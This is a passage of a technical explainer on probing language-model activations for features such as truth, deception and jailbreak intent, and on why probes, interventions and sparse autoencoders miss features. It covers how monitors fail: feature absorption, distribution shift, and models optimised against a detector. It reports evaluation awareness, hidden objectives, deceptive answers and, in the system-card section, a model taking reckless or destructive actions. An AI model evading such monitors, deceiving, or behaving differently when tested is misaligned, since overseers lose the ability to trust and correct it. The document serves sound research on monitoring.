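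*Truth is Universal* presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more realistic lies with 95% accuracy. But testing on negated statements checks for only some of the properties that correlate with truth. Another is whether the character the model is playing believes the statement, and many of the eight probes in the role-playing tests by von Klinski and colleagues failed on it. Varied training data can remove the correlations that someone has thought of. A high score is better evidence for the feature when the tests have separated it from more of these correlates.

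### When a network represents something

Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for an internal state of a system to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways that relate to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not upset the behaviour.
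- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

A street map of Toronto meets all four conditions for someone who uses it to navigate. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the inks, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information. A successful linear probe is evidence for the first two conditions. Testing the other two requires changing the system's state and observing what it does.

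Yetman also replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that even if a probe detects a correlate, its success shows that the activation indirectly carries information about the intended feature. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses their responses as information about objects. This reply is a good defence of the claim about information, but not of the claim about tracking. Someone who relies on a truth probe needs to know whether it will still work when the correlate no longer matches truth, and the negation test shows that a single "not" can be enough to cause a mismatch.

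Levinstein and Herrmann use a different set of conditions, from the philosopher Harding, which requires that the state be able to misrepresent the feature. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that correct and incorrect representations do not by themselves explain success and failure. For example, a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else is still useful to a driver who stays on the highways. The possibility of misrepresentation still makes a truth probe harder to score. When the probe gives a false statement a high score, either the probe has failed or the model mistakenly represents the statement as true and the probe has read this correctly.

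### Adding and removing a direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation while the model is running and compare its output with the original. To add a direction v with strength α, they replace h with

h + αv

To remove it, they first scale v to length one and then subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h − (v·h)v

If adding a French direction v to an activation makes the model write French, the direction can influence the model's language. Removing v leaves an activation whose inner product with v is zero. If this makes the model worse at French, the model was relying on the direction.

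Overlapping features complicate both interventions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the French vector (1, 0) turns the activation of a French text about France, (1.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8). It also turns the activation of an English text about France, (0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8), even though that text contains no French. Researchers therefore have to check that the intervention leaves other abilities intact. Harding's check is whether probes for other features still work afterwards.

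In a successful intervention on the Othello network, researchers who had found probes for "my stone" and "your stone" added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine". The network's next moves fitted the altered board. Yetman takes this as evidence that the network meets all four conditions for representing the board.

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a false statement about a Spanish word, and added the truth direction to the activations at the end of that last statement. They chose the strength so that adding the direction would change the probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the model's answer did not change and 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

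| Training data | Method | Effect in 13B model | Effect in 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| City statements | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| City statements and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| City statements and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
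| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Logistic regression and difference-in-means produced probes with very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. But when both directions were computed from city statements, the difference-in-means direction changed the smaller model's answer about six times as much as the logistic regression direction. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model's answer. The difference in influence makes sense if logistic regression tilts its vector to avoid interference, as Marks and Tegmark argue, while difference-in-means stays closer to the vector the model adds to represent truth.

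In the last row, the difference-in-means direction for likely text moved the model's answers nearly as much as the truth directions did, although probes trained on that text classified truth poorly. Part of the reason may be that truth and probability are closely correlated among the Spanish statements. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing that it represents the intended feature.

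A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Yetman compares it to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing the lightning would not have saved the house, but the lightning may still have contributed to the fire. Likewise, a model may carry the same information along several directions, so removing one may have no visible effect even if the model uses it.

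### Language, where detection and use agree

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found directions for individual languages that the model also appears to use. They took 100 sentences in a language and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active in all of them. Most of these features responded to punctuation, spacing and other things that all text shares. To filter them out, they ran sequences of random tokens through the model and discarded every feature that was also active in all of those sequences, which typically left fewer than five features per language.

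In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest remaining feature for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese was highly active on text in its own language and almost inactive on the others. When Wong and colleagues removed the top two features for a language at each layer, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions for the others hardly changed, with the largest effects in the later layers. When they instead added a language's features and told the model to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language", it tended to write in the language whose features they had added.

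English was the exception, as removing its features changed almost nothing. Its strongest feature was barely active even on English text. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, which would spread it over many features. This result fits the overall pattern, since the method found no strong detector for English.

The language a text is written in may be an unusually easy case. It affects nearly every word that comes next, so a model trained to predict text has to use it all the time. The benefit of tracking truth is less obvious. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) identify one in a small artificial model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones, knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. Their model first memorised individual facts and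 only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, after which its predictions improved. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

### Made-up entities, where detection and use part

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model invented an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a linear probe separated 50 questions about made-up entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

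The researchers compared a direction for refusal with two directions that were nearly perfect detectors. The first detector was a difference-in-means direction. The second was the average output-vocabulary vector for words that open cautious answers ("Unfortunately") minus the average for words that open confident ones ("The"). They built the refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot" and "No".

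| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary detector and refusal | 0.12 |
| Difference-in-means detector and refusal | −0.06 |
| The two detectors | 0.11 |
| Typical size for unrelated directions | 0.02 |

Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect the same thing almost perfectly. Suppose the average activations of two groups are 12 standard deviations apart, with equal and independent noise in every direction. A direction that has a cosine of 1/3 with the line between the averages still separates the groups by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Two such directions can have a cosine of only 1/9 with each other. When the difference between the groups is this large, many different directions can detect it.

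The interventions gave mixed results. Adding the difference-in-means detector made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the desired effect. Adding the vocabulary detector reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, so control partly worked, contrary to the paper's title. Removing the vocabulary detector's direction from the activation left the predicted next token for Norlandia essentially unchanged. The refusal direction was a weak detector of made-up entities, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

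Galeone and colleagues also tried rotating the vocabulary detector by 15 degrees towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, adding the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. It caused one wrong answer among 55 real questions. They compared this only with no intervention, so the result does not show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test with 20 made-up entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced a refusal rate between 80% and 90%.

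Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine to predict whether a direction that detects a feature can also steer the model. They could steer one feature, the model's choice between plain JSON (a data format) and JSON inside code marks. A single vocabulary direction detected this choice and, when they added it, switched the format every time. But a second format detector, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to the first. The cosine between separately built directions was close to chance both for this feature and for the one they could not steer.

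In Llama 3.2 1B, the vocabulary detector and refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.20, yet the model refused every question about a made-up entity and still answered questions about real ones. Some information about which entities exist must therefore reach its output in another way. A low cosine shows that two particular vectors differ, but not whether the model uses the information.

The detectors may also have responded partly to unusual tokens in the invented names. The length of the vector that the model assigns to a name before any layer has run already distinguished made-up from real entities with 83% accuracy. The researchers reply that one part of the model also separated obscure real entities from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that it tracks how much the model has learned about an entity. But obscure names are also rarer in text, so this result does not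 fully rule out unusual tokens as an explanation.

### Building one direction to detect and another to intervene

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, made a broader comparison, with 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included gender, language, grammatical number and the continent a city belongs to. They built directions from three kinds of data:

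- Activation values, by comparing activations at a word such as "she" with those at an alternative such as "he".
- Activation gradients, which show how a small change in the activation would alter the model's error in predicting that word.
- Parameter gradients, which show the same for a small change in the model's weights.

A method's detection score was its worst result on several measures, so to score well a direction had to separate the feature from both neutral text and rival features. The intervention score was the average change in the probability of the target word when the researchers strengthened or weakened the feature. They allowed only interventions that kept the model's general language score at or above 99% of its original value.

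Average differences in activation values worked best for detection, and average differences in parameter gradients worked best for intervention. Activation gradients had about twice the effect of activation values when added at the same place in the model, so most of the gradients' advantage did not depend on editing weights. Features from sparse autoencoders had the weakest effect on average.

A simple model suggests why. Suppose a later part of the network computes a feature's value as the inner product r·h. Adding a vector v of length one changes this value by r·v, which is largest when v points along r. The gradient recovers r, whereas the difference between activations estimates the representation vector, which may point elsewhere. The comparison also favors gradients because they measure the sensitivity of the same output that the intervention is meant to change.

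Part of the gap may come from timing. The activations for "she" and "he" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model outputs the word. Drechsel and Herbold tested this by also selecting sparse autoencoder features from the earlier position. The average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

Which method detects a feature better and which steers better can depend on the feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared logistic regression with difference-in-means on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression detected better and difference-in-means steered better. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the reverse was true, apparently in part because of the training data. The best layer for steering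 was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

### Whether a detector needs a causal role

One view is that a detector only has to be accurate. A doctor can rely on a thermometer even though it doesn't cause the fever. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster who gets every stock price movement right by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle never uses these corrected forecasts, but an investor can still rely on them. Drechsel and Herbold similarly recommend choosing a method according to its purpose, with activation values for detection and gradients for intervention.

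A direction can affect a model's output without detecting a feature well. In Gemma, the direction that produced refusals was a mediocre detector of made-up entities. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text strongly affected answers about truth but classified true and false statements badly. Choosing a monitor by its effect on the model could therefore lead to a worse one.

The argument for requiring a causal role is that people want to know about the model itself. If nothing in the model depends on the direction, a high score shows only that an outsider could work out from the activation that the answer is false. It does not show that the model knows this, just as the forecaster's corrected predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann agree with Yetman on this point, although they disagree about how much a successful probe shows.

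There is also a good practical reason to prefer a causal direction when two detectors are equally accurate. If deception depends on a direction, the model cannot easily stop using that direction and still deceive. But if the direction is only a by-product of deception, further training could remove it and leave the behaviour unchanged. This argument is weaker when a model has several routes to the same behaviour, as the separate detectors in Gemma and the unexplained refusals in Llama suggest it may.

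Testing a monitor on cases where the feature occurs without its likely correlates, or the correlates occur without the feature, is more useful than a successful intervention. But a claim about what a model believes or intends requires a successful intervention, however accurate the test is.

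## What a low score shows about absence

Suppose the deception probe scores an answer far below the threshold. From this score, someone could conclude that this probe vector detected nothing, that the answer is honest, or that the model does not deceive anyone. These conclusions require very different evidence.

### Four claims of absence

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| This direction is silent on this input | The score itself |
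| No linear probe finds the feature at this layer | Equal average activations with and without the feature |
| No test of any kind finds the feature at this layer | The failure of many tests of different kinds |
| The model never forms the feature on any input | Low scores on a large and varied sample of inputs, from a test that finds known cases |

The claims range from one about one direction and one input to one about every test and every input. Only the narrowest follows from a single low score. All of them are about the model rather than the text, which can be in Latin even if the model's activations carry no trace of that fact.

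### How a present feature can score low

A low score may mean that the probe vector is wrong, often because there were too few examples to fit it. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the true averages with and without the feature are 1 apart. A test along the true difference would have an AUROC of 0.76. But with 500 examples of each kind, noise alone makes the measured averages differ by about 4. The difference-in-means vector is therefore mostly noise, and its AUROC on new examples is only about 0.57. A researcher could easily conclude from this score that the model barely represents the feature.

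An autoencoder can have the right decoder vector for a feature and still fail to detect the feature, because the encoder vector, which does the detecting, can be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in an artificial setting where the true features were known, including 22 for which the autoencoder had a decoder vector with a cosine above 0.9. In a well-trained autoencoder, the units for 2 of these features never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, this happened for up to 17 of them.

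Interference can also cancel a feature's score, as it did for the French comment in a computer program. In an extreme case, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature lowers the other two scores by half its own strength, so when all three are equally strong, every score is zero. The activation is then the zero vector, as it is when all three are absent, so no test of the activation could distinguish the two cases.

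A score may be low because the feature is at a layer or token that the test does not cover. Researchers asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and looked for the letter in the activation at each word. Shi and colleagues report that from layer 18 onwards, this information has moved to the last token of the prompt. A test at the word itself therefore misses it at those layers.

Some features have a form that an inner product measures poorly or not at all, as the circles for days and months showed. Others are easy to measure but rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 90% chance of not containing it. A researcher would need about 3 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least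 once.

A model optimised against a particular detector may also score low on it while the behaviour remains.

### When every linear probe must fail

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear probe w·h + b does better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the feature. "Better" here means a lower average penalty, for any penalty that is a convex function of the score, such as squared error or the logarithmic penalty that logistic regression minimises. An equivalent condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

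One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex penalty is at least the penalty at the average score. If the two groups have the same average activations, they also have the same average score, so giving every case that score does at least as well as the predictor.

The other half starts from the best constant guess. If a share π of the cases has the feature, this guess is a probability of π every time. For logistic regression, the change in w that lowers the penalty fastest from there is

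π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the difference-in-means direction, up to scale. If the averages differ at all, a small enough step in this direction beats the constant.

A low score on one direction is far from enough to establish this condition. Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses. Belrose and colleagues applied it to parts of speech in BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a new classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method erased all the linear information by removing only 17 dimensions. Removing 17 is enough because the averages for 18 parts of speech can differ from the overall average in at most 17 independent directions.

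But equal averages do not rule out other differences. Suppose the four activations below are equally common, and the feature is present when the product of an activation's two entries is positive.

| Activation | Feature | Score with w = (1, 1) | Product of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | present | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | present | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | absent | 0 | −1 |

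The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the feature is present, so by the theorem no linear predictor does better than a constant. Every probe vector also has an AUROC of 0.5, even though the product of the activation's two entries detects the feature perfectly.

The inner product still has some use here. A threshold of 1 on the score in the table identifies half of the cases with the feature, with no false positives, for an accuracy of 75%. This is consistent with the theorem because the error rate is not a convex penalty. A rule that flags scores far from zero in either direction would classify every case correctly. Checking how the scores are distributed is therefore useful before concluding from an AUROC of 0.5 that the activations carry no information.

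A later layer can also make the feature easy to read. Two units of a multi-layer perceptron could compute

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂ − 1)

which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Every linear predictor would fail at one layer, and an inner product would work perfectly at the next.

### Leakage through a choice among several answers

A model can also act on a feature that no linear predictor finds. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied whether a feature erased from activations could still leak through the answers of a linear classifier later trained on them for a different task.

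A classifier with only two possible levels of confidence provably cannot leak the feature under certain assumptions, including that no classifier of this kind can find the feature directly. Equal averages do not guarantee that this assumption holds. In the four-point example, a classifier that separates (1, 1) from the other points has only two levels of confidence, but one of them reveals that the feature is present.

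A classifier with more than two answers can reveal the feature completely. Suppose it has one vector for each quadrant of the plane, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and picks the vector with the largest inner product. The inner products are linear, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step. This classifier identifies the quadrant of every point in the example. The quadrant determines whether the product of the entries is positive, so the classifier's answer reveals the feature.

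A language model chooses its next token by comparing the inner products of its final activation with a vector for each token. Earlier work assumed that this step was linear and so could not recover an erased feature. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this argument holds for the inner products but not for the choice of token. A feature could therefore influence what a model writes even if every linear probe on its final activations failed.

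An experiment by Belrose and colleagues shows how much influence can remain in practice. They erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, which reduced linear probes for gender to guessing. They then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession, and the typical difference between its detection rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The remaining difference does not prove that the classifier recovered gender, because the erasure equalized the averages for men and women over all biographies, not within each profession.

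### The failure of many tests

Yetman regards the failure of one probe as poor evidence that a feature is absent, and compares it to a scavenger hunt in which a child gets stuck, which shows very little about whether an adult could follow the clues. Yetman therefore recommends trying many different probes. If they all fail, this is strong evidence that the activation carries no information about the feature, although later findings could overturn that conclusion.

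A failed probe is evidence that the activations contain neither the feature nor its correlates, since either would have let the probe succeed. In this respect failure is better evidence than success, because a successful probe may have found only a correlate.

Low scores from several probes are stronger evidence of absence when the probes differ more from one another. Ten linear probes trained on the same layer with the same labels are likely to fail for the same reason. On the Othello network, for example, more linear probes for black and white stones would probably have done no better than the first ones, but changing the labels to "mine" and "yours" helped.

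Nonlinear probes can detect features that linear probes miss, but they can miss features too. Belrose and colleagues report that when other researchers tried to erase features with nonlinear kernel methods, classifiers that used a different kernel could sometimes still detect them. If one kind of nonlinear probe fails to find a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that other kinds would fail.

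In theory, inner products alone could show that activations carry no information about a feature. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that two distributions are identical if their scores have the same distribution along every direction. So if no probe vector beat chance at any threshold, no test could distinguish activations with the feature from those without it. But nobody can check every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and small differences would go undetected with a limited number of examples.

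Belrose and colleagues note that an activation could also contain information in encrypted form, which no practical test could decode. This matters less for claims about what the model uses, because its later layers would also have to decode the information.

### Positive controls and the rule of three

A low score is stronger evidence that a feature is absent if the same test reliably gives high scores to positive controls, which are cases known to have the feature. The controls have to go through the whole procedure, with the same layer, tokens and threshold, because a fault at any step can cause a miss.

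Suppose a probe flags every one of 300 independent answers known to be deceptive. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is therefore at most about 1%. In general, if a probe misses none of n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Positive controls | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
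|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The controls have to be independent. If the 300 answers are rewordings of only ten lies, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, for which the limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to cases like the controls. If one real deception in ten is of a kind that the controls did not include and the probe always misses, the overall miss rate is at least 10%, however well the probe did on the controls. Apollo Research's deception probe did much better on lies that a prompt had requested than on models trained to hide something, so requested lies would have been misleading controls for those models.

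A whole investigation can have a positive control too. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. Three of the teams found the objective. This shows that such an investigation can work, but it tested only one of the many things a model might hide.

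### How far a low score lowers the probability

Bayes' rule turns error rates into a probability that the feature is present. If π is the probability before the test, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the probability after a low score is

π(1 − t) / (π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The table assumes a false positive rate of 1%.

| Miss rate of the probe | Probability after a low score, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
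|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 27% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 34% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 49% |

The Apollo Research probe missed roughly 27% of cases in the role-playing set after researchers corrected its threshold. A low score from a probe with that miss rate is useful evidence that the feature is absent, but far from proof. If a probe misses 95% of cases, a low score gives almost no evidence of absence.

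The same rule shows why low scores from many probes are strong but not conclusive evidence of absence. Suppose three probes each miss 27% of deceptive answers. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same deceptive answer only 2% of the time, and three low scores reduce the probability that an answer is deceptive from 50% to about 2%. But suppose 5% of deceptive answers take a form that no linear probe can detect. Then no number of low scores from linear probes can reduce the probability below about 5%, so a different kind of test would help more than another hundred linear probes.

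Low scores for a rare feature are nearly always correct, but this may be mostly because the feature is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of the time. A low score is evidence of absence only to the extent that it reduces the probability that the feature is present.

Low scores on many inputs can also put an upper bound on how often a model forms a feature. Suppose a probe that detects 73% of deceptive answers finds none among a million randomly chosen answers. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 4 answers in a million are deceptive. In practice, someone would also have to check thousands of honest answers that the probe wrongly flagged. Testing more answers would lower the bound, but never to zero, and the bound would hold only for inputs chosen in the same way.

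### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which would support claims about every input without sampling inputs. If a model had no superposition and each feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be enough.

"Toy Models of Superposition" described three ways to get a complete list of a model's features: training models without superposition, working out the feature directions after training, or combining the two by training models with less superposition. All three looked difficult for large models. Removing superposition would probably make a model perform worse. Working out the directions after training would mean decomposing a table of activations for perhaps millions of neurons and billions of tokens, without knowing how many features to look for. Even a complete list would be only a step towards ruling out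 harmful behaviour, because such behaviour could arise from a combination of features that each look harmless.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to work out the directions after training, and their lists are incomplete. Shi and colleagues report a formula fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. If an autoencoder has D units, the share of the activations' variance it fails to reconstruct is about

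0.186 + 2.708 D^−0.317

This gives 31% for 16,000 units and 22% for a million. Extrapolating to unlimited units still leaves about 19%, although better methods might reduce that.

The missing part may matter more than its share of the variance suggests. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into a small part, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping in a second concept's small part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead.

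A concept can also be missing from the list because the model does not represent it well. In a network trained on chess games, autoencoders did worst on the strategy concepts that linear probes also detected poorly. Training a probe for a missing concept can therefore help show whether the autoencoder or the model is responsible.

### Feature absorption

A test can miss a feature even when that feature is on the list. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes autoencoder units that seem to represent a general feature but don't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific unit activates instead.

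The main example in Shi and colleagues' paper is a unit in Gemma-2-2B that responds to words beginning with S. It does not activate on the word "short", but a unit specific to that word does. They report that switching off the "short" unit lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average for the other letters, by more than 6, while no other unit had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" unit's vector. The model was therefore using the first-letter information even though the S unit was inactive.

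Absorption happens because training rewards autoencoders for keeping their units inactive. Let a₁ be the representation vector for "begins with S" and a₂ the one for "is the word short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length one. An autoencoder with one unit for each feature would have both units active on "short", with a total activity of 2. It can reduce the total with these encoder vectors e and decoder vectors d:

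e₁ = a₁ − a₂, d₁ = a₁

e₂ = a₂, d₂ = a₁ + a₂

For any other word beginning with S, the activation is a₁, so the first unit scores 1 and the second scores 0. For "short", the activation is a₁ + a₂, so the first unit scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the second scores 1. The second unit's decoder vector restores both features. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1.

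A probe with w = a₁ would still give "short" a score of 1, so the feature remains linearly accessible. But someone who relies on the unit labelled "begins with S" to detect the feature would miss it here. A unit labelled "deception" might similarly miss a kind of deception that has its own unit.

The cases where a unit fails to respond to its feature follow no obvious pattern. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, gives the example of a unit that responds to 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Looking at the texts on which a unit is most active would not reveal the misses, since the feature is present in all of those texts.

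Adding more units makes the list more complete but can make each unit less reliable. In the benchmark, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 units improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except one, which learns its units in nested groups. In *A is for Absorption*, autoencoders with very few active units tended to have first-letter units that were usually right when active but missed many words, while the opposite was true with many active units. Tuning these settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

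*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement from first letters to families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption if all the main units for the feature are practically zero and a single other unit supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. The test requires a good probe for the feature, so nobody can use it to measure absorption for a feature they have not thought of.

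### An audit of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's researchers had studied the model's internals as well as its behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, they used a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

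One thing they looked for was evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model takes its situation to be a test. Developers worry about it because a model might behave better in tests than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, another online summary of the card, gives this breakdown of the turns in Anthropic's main behavioural tests:

| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness detected | 83.0% |
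| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the model's text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

In about 29% of whole transcripts, the analysis found internal signs that the model was aware of being tested. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". It did not conclude that the model was unaware.

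The breakdown includes a rough positive control: the 1.1% of turns in which the model's own text showed awareness of a test. The analysis clearly detected this awareness in the activations in only 0.3% of all turns, so it missed about three-quarters of these cases. If it missed unspoken awareness equally often, the true share of turns with unspoken awareness would be about 24% instead of 6.5%. Some of those extra turns may be among the unclear ones, and spoken and unspoken awareness may look different inside the model. Still, the share of turns in which the model was truly unaware could be a good deal lower than the 83% in which the analysis found nothing.

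Two Anthropic system cards from June 2026 report finding unwanted features. The Claude Mythos 5 card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on behaviour. That finding weakens claims of absence based on tests, because a feature that is inactive in every test might still be active in real use.

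## Detection on inputs unlike the training data

The last premise of the argument for an inner-product test is that what held for the training data still holds for the inputs people later test. Those inputs are seldom the same kind of text as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build a test and the inputs it later classifies. The new inputs may be longer, for example, or come from real users instead of researchers. A shift can make a test fail even when the model has not changed.

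### What a shift does to the scores

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average training activations without and with the feature. On the new inputs, suppose these averages move by s₀ and s₁. The average score without the feature then changes by w·s₀, and the gap between the two average scores becomes

w·(μ₁ − μ₀) + w·(s₁ − s₀)

If both averages move by the same vector, the second term is zero. All scores then rise or fall together, and only the threshold is wrong. If the averages move differently, the gap can change. It can shrink when attacks in the new data are less blatant, when harmless texts look more like attacks, or when part of the gap came from a correlate that no longer occurs with the feature. It can even become negative, as it did for truth probes on negated sentences.

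The table shows invented examples that assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold that originally gave 5% false positives. The last column gives the detection rate with the threshold reset to give 5% false positives on the new inputs.

| Change | Average score without the feature | With it | False positives | Detected | AUROC | Detected after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
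| None | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Only scores without the feature rise by 1 | 1 | 3 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Scores with the feature fall by 2 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.76 | 26% |
| A correlate reverses | 0 | −1 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.4% |

A new threshold completely repairs the test only when all scores have shifted by the same amount. If the gap between scores for inputs with and without the feature has shrunk, a new threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If the gap has reversed, no threshold helps, and the test needs a different direction from w. Flipping the sign of w would work on the new inputs but fail on the old ones.

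Detection depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap. In the earlier example with correlated noise, losing the correlation left the gap unchanged but increased the noise along the probe vector. Correcting for this also requires a new probe direction.

One can use some labelled examples of the new kind to find out which problem a test has. If its AUROC on them is as high as before, the direction still works and at most the threshold needs changing. If the AUROC has fallen, one can fit a new probe to some of the examples and try it on the rest. If the new probe works, the activations still contain the information, but the old direction no longer separates the examples well. If it fails too, the model may not represent the feature linearly on such inputs.

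### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how thresholds set on curated prompts perform on real ones. They studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. One detector was a logistic regression trained on Llama-2's activations for 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. They set its threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions exceeded it. On harmless messages from real users, the false positive rate was 19.8%. The small sample cannot explain the increase, since a threshold set on 200 prompts should give a false positive rate between about 2% and 8% on more prompts of the same kind.

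The researchers then set new thresholds using messages from real users. This brought the false positive rate back down, but the detectors now missed a large share of some kinds of jailbreak, in some cases despite a high AUROC. The third row of the invented table shows one possible reason. Only the harmless prompts had changed, so their scores could be closer to those of the jailbreaks. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging harmless prompts then lets more jailbreaks through.

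Resetting a threshold is still the remedy that takes the least work, because it requires only harmless examples, which are easy to collect. The same examples can also show that a probe has been damaged. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that measuring the false positive rate on trusted harmless prompts revealed most of the model updates that had damaged a probe, while checking how well the probe ranked prompts missed most of them.

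### The Gemini probes on long inputs

A change in input length caused the clearest failure on record in a system intended for real use. Kramár and colleagues trained probes, almost entirely on short inputs, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long test inputs, they surrounded a request with code from related GitHub repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested multi-turn conversations, including harmless ones about security that resembled the beginning of an attack.

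| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, running average and maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
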